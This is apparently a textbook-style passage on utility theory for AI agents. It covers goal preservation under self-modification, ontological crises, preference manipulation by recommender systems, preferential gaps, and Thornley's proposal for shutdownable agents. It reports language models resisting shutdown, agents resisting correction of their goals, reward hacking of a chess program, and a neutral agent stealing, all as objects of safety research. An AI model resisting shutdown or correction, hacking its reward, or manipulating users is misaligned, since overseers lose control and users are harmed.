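Even if a designer finds the right function, an agent that can alter its own program may not keep it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates its future. (Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A program that updates its estimates as it plays is still following one policy, which says how to respond to each history.)

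Suppose the booking program finds a similar bug. Its utilities for a direct flight, a one-stop flight and no trip are 1, 0.7 and 0, its bookings average 0.8 per request, and its discount factor is 0.9. With the new function every outcome would be worth 1, so it would have no reason to book well, and its bookings might average 0.4 by the original function. The three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would compare the options as follows:

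| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever function it will have at the time | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting how the changed agent will behave | 8 | 4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, and may afterwards care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it could damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its utility function unchanged.

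The realistic agent's reasoning doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Let u be its present utility function and v any replacement. After the change, the agent would follow the policy that is best according to v. By definition, that policy can't score higher on u than the policy that is best according to u. So replacing u with v can't raise expected u, and it lowers expected u unless the policy that is best according to v is also best according to u.

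*Model-based Utility Functions* proved an earlier version of this result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster, however it breaks ties. The designer therefore doesn't need to penalise self-modification.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs, so a function over sensor readings can stay fixed and still stop tracking what the designer cares about. For example, a realistic chess program whose utility is the reward it receives will keep that function, but it may hack the chessboard software to report a win after every move.

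The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines whether any procedure that always finishes can evaluate a self-modification, and places the question among the classical limits of computability. One such limit is Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will behave in some specified way. An agent could accept only changes it can prove beneficial, like the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. It would then forgo any improvement it couldn't prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows that if an agent optimises a proxy for its true objective, its score on the true objective can fall while its goals stay the same.

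### Omohundro's claim

The argument for realistic agents makes an older claim by Omohundro precise. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless something counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions, since, as Omohundro put it in the talk, "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". An agent that loves books should guard against acquiring the goal of burning them, because its future self would then work against what it now values.

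Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by giving high utility to having the number zero stored in its place. It might take up so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting the parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might gain by adding a desire for revenge and letting its rivals see it, to deter them. Omohundro called these cases odd, but the revenge case could be common among agents that bargain and can inspect each other's code.

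Even without these exceptions, the claim holds only if the agent represents its goals, foresees how changes to itself would affect its behaviour, and judges the results by its present goals. The tic-tac-toe lookup table has no utility function to protect, and an observer who fits a utility function to the booking program's past choices can't infer from it what the program would do if it could edit its own code. Some language models generate statements that they would dislike having their values changed, but we need experiments to find out what such statements predict.

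*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses goal preservation as a candidate for a convergent goal, meaning one that helps with a very wide range of other goals. If it is convergent, we can expect it without knowing what an agent ultimately wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a similar argument about self-preservation. It separates the claim that surviving would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals from the easily confused claim that the agent is likely to try to survive. The same distinction applies to goal preservation. The booking program might keep its utilities safer by locking its operators out, but this doesn't make it likely to do so. It may never consider the option, or it may stand to lose more than it would gain by trying.

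In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't change the prediction for a realistic agent, which decides whether to run the command while it still has its old function. That function assigns 4 to being replaced and 8 to being kept.

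If the original function contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose function is supposed to change as it learns about people's values will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. So a fixed function is desirable only if the designer got it right, or wrote it so that the agent accepts corrections. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that accept updates. An agent that doesn't mind being changed might be given a reason to change itself, so the paper also defines a test that caps the value of having a changed goal at the value of keeping the present one. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal gave the agent an incentive to tamper with it. A "recursively corrigible" goal also gives the agent no incentive to build other agents that resist correction.

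### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can keep its utility function and still lose the ability to apply it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, in which case the agent can no longer use the function to evaluate any state. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model.

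An agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same whatever it believes about the world. But de Blanc objects that designers care about changes in the world, and any signal that reaches the agent is only a proxy for them. He proposes translating the old utilities into the new model instead.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for probabilities that link each cell in one model to the cells in the other, so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. The utility of a new cell is then the average utility of the old cells it corresponds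 to.

In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the middle cell split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end therefore got utility 1 and every other cell got 0, as the designer would want. But if the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same probabilities would have given utility 1 to the second cell of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it is much less obvious that the designer meant this. De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and becomes impractical for large models.

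Two papers from 2025 study when a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee that a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. In the exact case with two observed quantities, an observer must be able to calculate the concept's value from either quantity alone, and once the observer knows that value, neither quantity can give any further information about the other. A concept that meets both conditions is called a natural latent, and temperature comes close to being one. We can estimate the temperature of a tank of gas from either half, and once we know it, the molecules in one half tell us almost nothing more about those in the other. So the goal of de Blanc's temperature agent may be easier to translate than its designer feared. But many goals are not about anything close to a natural latent, and natural latents don't always exist.

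*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a list of features, each with a numerical value in every possible course of events. A linear translation recovers the old features as weighted sums of the new ones. Suppose a booking agent's utility falls by 2 for each hour of travel, and its new model has separate features for hours in the air and hours on the ground. Travel time is the sum of the two, so an hour of either kind lowers utility by 2. If the new model recorded only the distance flown, the agent couldn't recover the travel time or apply its old utilities.

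A designer who expects an agent to revise its model therefore has to fix both the utilities and a method for translating them into a new model. De Blanc suggests listing the models the agent might adopt and translating the function into all of them before switching the agent on. This works only if the designer can foresee those models.

### When people's preferences change

The people an agent serves may also change what they want. Even an agent that is uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it from their behaviour usually assumes that the function stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their version of a Markov decision process, a person's reward function can change from step to step, and the AI system's actions can affect how it changes.

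Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 over two steps and +100 over three, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

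Using Bob's initial preferences instead would protect him in this case, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he somehow recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

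Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it works |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or misery later on |
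| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on these, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unaffected | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait, which pleases now and destroys trust later |
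| Privileged reward | Those that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

An agent can pursue most of these objectives with a single fixed utility function, as long as the function ranges over histories that include the person's changing preferences. So keeping the function fixed doesn't determine which of the person's preferences the agent should serve. Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't determine this either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, while a long one gives the agent time to change people's preferences and benefit from doing so.

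Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires the system's policy to score at least as well as doing nothing on every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where any change that raised its score on one reward function would lower its score on another. This permits influence that every version of the person would accept. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. That might be tolerable for a recommender system, but people use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change.

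## Modelling preferences that leave some options unranked

Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD, an objective that leaves two policies unranked when one scores higher on some of a person's possible reward functions and lower on others. No single utility function can represent such a preferential gap, so an agent that has gaps must be modelled differently, and an observer needs some way to tell a gap from indifference.

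### The small-improvement test

Suppose the booking program has no preference between a direct flight (D) and a one-stop flight (S). Adding a small fee to the direct flight gives D−, which the program likes less than D. If the program is indifferent between D and S, it must prefer S to D−, because S is as good as D and D is better than D−. If it also has no preference between D− and S, it has a preferential gap between D and S rather than indifference.

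In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) turns this test into a definition. A sweetening of an option is anything the agent prefers to it, and a souring is anything the agent likes less. An agent is indifferent between two options if it lacks a preference between them and every sweetening or souring of either one would create a preference. If it lacks a preference and at least one sweetening or souring wouldn't create one, it has a gap. So a single improvement that creates no preference reveals a gap, but no number of improvements that do create one can prove indifference, since a smaller improvement might not.

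The improvement has to be small because a large one settles most choices, whether or not there is a gap. In the earlier choice between making two more people literate and helping two more people reach the age of sixty, free notebooks for the literacy class probably wouldn't settle the matter for someone who can't decide, but an extra thousand pupils might.

An agent with a gap still has to choose. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. On this definition, a program with a gap books D on some days and S on others, and continues to do so after the fee appears. Noise in the agent's choices can look much the same, which is one reason forced-choice tests can hide gaps.

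### Aumann's doubts about completeness

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. All the axioms misdescribe real people, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rational choice. Some comparisons are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and can't give an honest answer. Others are too complicated to judge, and the person may prefer not to decide. He asked whether it was rational to force a decision in such cases.

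People may also have only rough preferences. In Aumann's example, someone prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 3/4 chance of coffee and a 1/4 chance of tea, and prefers the gamble if those chances are reversed, but won't say at what odds they would switch. The standard construction of a utility function depends on those odds. Similarly, a traveller might join the waiting list for a direct flight if the chance of a seat is 0.8, refuse if it is 0.6, and have no view in between. If an interviewer insists on a single number and records 0.7, that number reflects the interviewer's influence as much as the traveller's preferences.

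Aumann showed that a utility function can still partly represent preferences that leave some options unranked. If the preferences satisfy independence and a weak form of continuity, there is a function whose expected value is higher for A than for B whenever the agent prefers A to B. But the expected value may also be higher for A when the agent doesn't rank the two. A designer who maximises this function will never pick an option when the agent prefers another available one, but an observer can't tell from the function alone which options the agent leaves unranked.

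### A set of utility functions

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) recovered the missing information in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* by using several utility functions at once. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B.

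The agent strictly prefers option A to option B if every utility function in the set gives A at least as much expected utility as B, and at least one gives A more. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the agent has a gap, meaning that it leaves the two options unranked. If the set contains only one function, this is the expected utility representation from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

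Suppose the booking program now has to serve both a traveller and an employer. This traveller minds changing planes more than the earlier one did, and the employer cares mostly about cost.

| Option | Traveller's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight (D) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| One-stop flight (S) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Direct flight with a small fee (D−) | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Both functions give D a higher utility than D−, so the program prefers D to D−. The traveller's function ranks D above S and the employer's ranks S above D, so the program leaves D and S unranked. It also leaves D− and S unranked, because the fee is far too small to reverse either party's preference. D and S therefore pass the test for a gap.

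The program also needs a rule for choosing. Thornley uses one called Maximality, under which an agent never picks an option if it prefers another one on offer, and picks at random among the rest. Given all three flights, the program books D or S but never D−. Given only S and D−, it may book either. (Whether someone could lead it from D to S and then to D−, and which choice rules would prevent this, is part of the money pump problem.)

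Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of the traveller's and the employer's functions to the set changes no comparison, because whenever both functions favour an option, their average does too. An observer who fits two functions to an agent's choices therefore can't conclude that the agent has two distinct parts of any kind.

Fitting several utility functions is possible in practice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated a person who had two hidden utility functions and could keep more than one of the options offered. Given the number of functions in advance, a statistical model recovered both from 100 such choices, up to changes that would leave the choices the same.

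### Weighted sums and strict priorities

Most designers would avoid the gap by adding the two utilities together. If w is the weight on the traveller, the combined utility is w × (traveller's utility) + (1 − w) × (employer's utility):

| w | D | S | D− | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 | S ≻ D ≻ D− |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | D ≻ S ~ D− |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.67 | D ≻ D− ≻ S |

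Every weight produces a complete ranking. With equal weights, the program is indifferent between S and D−, and removing the fee settles the choice, as the small-improvement test requires for indifference.

The weight is hard to choose because each party's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. We could double all the employer's numbers without changing the employer's choices. But with equal weights, the doubled numbers give D a score of 0.8 and S a score of 1.0, so the program books the one-stop flight instead. A set of functions avoids this problem because using one doesn't require comparing the two parties' units.

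A lexicographic order also removes the gap by giving one party absolute priority. If the traveller comes first, the ranking is D ≻ D− ≻ S, and the employer's utility matters only when two options give the traveller exactly the same utility. Like the earlier program that put avoiding the "no trip" outcome first, a program with this order violates continuity and so has no expected utility function.

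People who have to choose between options they can't compare may do something like weighting their utilities. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who takes a weighted sum of two utilities, with a slightly different weight each time. Suppose an office manager books flights this way, with weights that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. The manager chooses D over S whenever the weight is above 5/11, which is about 82 per cent of the time, and chooses D− over S half the time. But the manager never chooses D− over D, because no weight favours it. An observer who assumes a single utility function will conclude that the manager makes mistakes, although the manager's two utilities never change.

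Benavoli and colleagues argue that this matters for human oversight of AI. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. If the human never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than the other two options. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring only exposes a good plan to human error, so the robot doesn't defer. They tested this in 1,000 simulations in which robots learned one utility function from 30 noisy preferences. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the function never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

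Forcing people to choose between options makes a consistent person look error-prone, which gives an overconfident robot a reason to avoid oversight. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies usually collect data for aligning language models by making people pick one of two answers. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the answers. If the human is consistent, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by the robot's standard. The robot may defer but doesn't have to, so the modeller must still specify what it does when its options are incomparable.

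### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

The most developed use of preferential gaps in AI design is Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem. The problem is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down has a reason to cause it.

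An agent that is indifferent between options can still have a reason to influence when it is shut down. Suppose it is indifferent between making one paperclip before an early shutdown and five before a late one. If it then finds a way to make two before an early shutdown, it prefers that to making five before a late one, so it has a reason to bring about the early shutdown. To avoid this, its lack of preference has to survive small improvements to either option, which makes it a preferential gap rather than indifference.

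Thornley calls a complete course of events a trajectory and measures its length by how long the agent runs before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent may prefer five paperclips to four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

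An agent can rarely choose how long it runs before shutdown and can usually only make early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley therefore adds a further condition, that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not pay to shift the probabilities between them. For example, suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley argues that an agent willing to spin the wheel on Monday but that pays to bias it on Tuesday is hardly competent, and that training would tend to remove such behaviour because it wastes the user's money.

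The condition is plausible when the agent is indifferent between two options, but much less obvious when it has a gap between them. Suppose the booking program is about to toss a coin to choose between D and S. For a small fee, it can raise the chance of D to nine in ten. The fee lowers both parties' utilities by 0.05, whichever flight the program books.

| | Traveller's expected utility | Employer's expected utility |
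|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Pay | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The two functions rank paying and not paying differently, so the program has a gap between those options, and under Maximality it might pay. An agent can therefore have gaps of the kind that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok describe and still violate Thornley's condition. Experiments are needed to find out whether training an agent to have gaps about shutdown also stops it paying to influence shutdown.

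If the condition does hold, the agent is what Thornley calls neutral: it never pays to shift probability between shutdown times. Take a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that its operators want to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip now and makes a later shutdown more likely:

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Expected total |
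|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. In both cases, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, so the neutral agent allows it. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always uses some resources, if only time and computing power, so a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown.

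Neutrality alone often doesn't settle a choice. Suppose one action earns a user $1 straight away, and another earns nothing now but $3 later if the agent is still running. The first is better if shutdown is early and the second if it is late. Thornley adds further conditions under which the agent adds up its expected utility given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. The first action then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

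Thornley expects a competent agent to give every shutdown time some probability, whatever it does. Such an agent ranks all the options it faces after training, because choices between options it leaves unranked come up only in training. An observer would find a complete, transitive ranking, but no expected utility function would fit it, because the agent violates the independence axiom.

Thornley proves this with three lotteries. X gives a total of 1 if shutdown is early and 6 if it is late, with a 0.2 chance of late shutdown. Y gives 1 if early and 5 if late, with a 0.8 chance of late shutdown. The agent prefers X. But suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets its chosen lottery or a third one, in which shutdown is certainly late and the total is 1. Given late shutdown, the average total is about 1.8 for the mixture with X and 2.8 for the mixture with Y, so the agent prefers the mixture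 with Y.

The same quirk gives the agent a reason to bind itself in advance. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent waiting for a coin toss prefers to build a robot that will resist shutdown if the toss goes one way, although the agent wouldn't resist once it had seen the result. Thornley replies that building such a robot takes resources and that a neutral agent won't spend extra resources to hide it, so people can notice and intervene.

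### Training an agent to choose at random

The training method pays an agent less for choosing the same length repeatedly. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced it with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The agent plays many rounds in the same grid without remembering earlier ones. In round i, a coin of value c earns

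λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could have collected given the length it chose.

Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same initial reward. The first factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in round 1 gets a factor of 0.95 for repeating it in round 2 and 1.05 for switching. If it always chooses the long run, the factor falls to about 0.2 by round 32. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember its last choice, so the best it can do is choose each length with probability one half and collect as much as possible whichever length it chooses.

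In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to grids the agent has never seen. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two. With one standard learning algorithm, agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0 and those trained by the new method scored 0.75. The latter also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length (0.74 against 0.67), perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

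A June 2026 follow-up, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports the latest experiments. The researchers trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario offered a good and a bad short option, and a good and a bad long one. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long option fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models still avoided the bad options almost completely.

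The more informative test measured whether the models would accept a lower score given each shutdown time in order to influence shutdown. In its 500 scenarios, as in the paperclip case, influencing shutdown lowered that score but raised the expected score. The models had never trained on scenarios involving chance.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
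| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of scenarios where influencing was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Training the models to have gaps in their preferences did make them less willing to accept a loss to influence shutdown, which the theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gives no reason to expect. But 0.30 is still far from the zero probability that a neutral agent would have. The control scenarios also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score given each shutdown time, as a neutral agent would. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned something closer to a general aversion to influencing shutdown.

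Treating random choice as the sign of a lack of preference is also risky with language models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that leading models fail to sample properly even from simple distributions. When asked to write a multiple-choice question, for example, they make "C" the correct answer far too often. A model could therefore lack a preference and still choose the same option every time. The June experiments avoided part of this problem by reading the probabilities the models assigned to each labelled option instead of sampling answers. This is harder with an agent that reasons at length before acting, because it may settle on an option partway through.

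### Giving shutdown strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution that keeps completeness and gives up continuity. Their agent receives an instruction either to shut down or to keep running, and gets a bonus for following it on top of the utility of its task. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 3, a bonus of 10 is enough for three tasks but not for four. An infinite bonus would be enough for any number of tasks, but every obedient option would have infinite utility, so the agent couldn't rank good work above bad.

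A lexicographic order avoids both problems. The agent first compares options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only when they tie. This order gives the "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper. Such utilities let one value outweigh any finite number of others. In their model, a large finite bonus also works if the total value of the tasks has a known limit, although they describe non-Archimedean utilities as necessary.

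Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, just as they have a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But in their model, the robot directly chooses whether shutdown happens. A real agent can only affect the chance that it will obey a future instruction, and almost anything it does might change that chance slightly. If the agent ranks actions by that chance first, it could spend all its time checking its off switch instead of doing its task. They also leave open how to build the lexicographic system, whereas Thornley's proposal includes a training method.

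### Is the problem well posed?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that designers need anything so unusual. An earlier theorem by Thornley describes what an agent will do about its shutdown button given its preferences over the results, but nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but if its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, which should matter to an agent that cares about harm. The bonus in Benavoli and colleagues' model similarly makes the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the instruction.

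Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence for shutdown resistance thin. In the most thorough study, by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working through a list of maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of trials after learning that the next step would shut them down. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by strengthening the instruction and explaining how to comply with it. None of the tasks involved serious harm.

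These points weaken the claim that agents will resist shutdown by default. They are less effective against Thornley's proposal, which is a precaution in case training fails to make an agent care about what people want. A dog that doesn't care about its owner's wishes won't drop anything. Thorstad replies that people who expect such indifference from agents need to argue for it, and that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being willing to cause a catastrophe.

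Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse. In one of Cullen and colleagues' scenarios, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the coin worth 4, while a neutral agent takes each coin half the time and averages 3. The neutral agent would still take the first coin half the time if the second were worth 100. Cullen and colleagues give both agents a perfect score for usefulness because they measure each agent's performance relative to how long it chose to run before shutdown.

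Thornley answers that deployed agents won't choose between fixed lengths, so they won't choose at random in this way and can still make long-term investments. They do lose whatever they could have gained by changing the chance of shutdown, which can be a lot. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step, but stealing raises the chance of shutdown before then from 1 to 99 per cent. The honest option is worth $100 on average and theft is worth $3. A neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more for any given shutdown time. It will then let its operators shut it down, and Thornley suggests that they retrain it to care about the law as well as the money.

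## Checking whether an agent can be exploited through its preferences

An agent with circular preferences can pay repeatedly to switch options and end up with the option it started with. For example, the earlier agent chooses the faster of two flights if they differ by more than an hour, and the cheaper one otherwise. It prefers flight Y to flight X, Z to Y, and X to Z.

Suppose it holds a ticket for X, and a broker offers to exchange tickets at their listed prices ($300 for X, $200 for Y and $100 for Z) for a fee of $5 per swap:

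| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| X for Y | Y is cheaper and only 50 minutes slower | $5 |
| Y for Z | Z is cheaper and only 50 minutes slower | $10 |
| Z for X | X is 100 minutes faster | $15 |

The agent gets back $100 in each of the first two swaps and pays $200 in the third, so the fares cancel out. It holds X again but has paid $15 in fees. By its own rule it is worse off, because X takes just as long and now costs more. The broker can then repeat the trades. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. The broker could have charged much more, since the agent ignores price when it swaps Z for X and would have paid $5,000 for that swap.

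The pump relies on several assumptions:

- The agent makes any trade it prefers, even for a small fee. (If it really prefers one flight to another, some fee should be small enough to be worth paying.)
- It considers each trade on its own and doesn't plan ahead.
- Someone knows its preferences, has the right tickets and offers them in the right order.
- Its preferences stay the same throughout and cover only flights and money. If "X after being cheated" counted as a separate outcome, the agent could refuse the last swap.

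### Planning ahead

The agent can avoid being exploited by this broker if it plans ahead and knows that three offers are coming and that the broker will leave after any refusal. It can predict that it would swap Z for X at the third offer. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with X and $15 of fees, which it likes less than keeping Y, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer would then leave it with Y for a $5 fee. It prefers that to keeping X, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second. Game theorists use the term "backward induction" for this method of reasoning from the last choice to the first.

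A more persistent broker can get round it. In Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the broker doesn't give up after a refusal, and backward induction then leads the agent back into the circle. But this works only if the agent trusts itself to choose rationally later, even after choices it should never have made. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), strengthened the pump to remove that weakness. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls the resulting scheme the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with X, and the broker makes each offer only if the agent has refused the ones before it:

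1. Pay $5 and keep X, and the broker leaves.
2. Swap X for Z, free of charge.
3. Swap X for Y, free of charge.

The agent would take Y at the third offer, because it prefers Y to X. It would take Z at the second, because it prefers Z to the Y it would otherwise end up with. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to Z. The agent prefers X with a $5 fee to Z, so it pays $5 for a ticket it already holds. It would pay any other sum too, because it ignores price when comparing X with Z. Gustafsson extends the scheme so that a cyclic agent that does care about price also loses more than a million dollars, as long as small payments don't change its preferences.

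The agent doesn't have to trust a future self that has already made a mistake. Suppose it were reasonable to refuse both of the first two offers. The agent would then take Y at the third, which would make refusing Z a mistake, contradicting the supposition. So if it is reasonable to refuse the first offer, the agent takes Z at the second, and it would rather have paid the $5.

The same scheme works on cycles of any length, even if the agent can't compare every pair of options. So an agent that chooses by its preferences at every step can be exploited if those preferences contain a cycle, no matter how well it plans.

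An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose the company pays all the fares, and a second agent treats two flights as equally good unless one is more than an hour faster. It is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but it prefers X to Z. If small fees break the agent's ties, they can create a cycle. The agent then prefers X with a $2 fee to Z, Z to Y with a $1 fee, and Y with a $1 fee to X with a $2 fee, so the Upfront Money Pump works again. If small fees don't break its ties, the agent behaves as if it had preferential gaps. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity therefore depends on first showing that agents with such gaps can be exploited too, which is much harder.

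### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then stick to that plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. At the third offer, a resolute agent keeps X, although it would take Y if it faced the same choice without a plan.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about, refusing a flight it prefers is irrational. If making the plan changes its preferences, the new preferences may be safe from exploitation, but only because they are no longer cyclic. If the agent refuses because it hates being cheated, it is letting a past loss affect its decision. By the third offer in the original three-swap pump, for example, it has already lost the chance to keep X for free.

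These objections concern what rationality requires. A programmer who wants a cyclic agent to keep its money can write code that makes a plan and follows it, whether or not following the plan is rational. But such an agent's preferences no longer determine what it does, so an observer who has seen it choose Y over X in a simple choice will wrongly expect it to accept the third offer.

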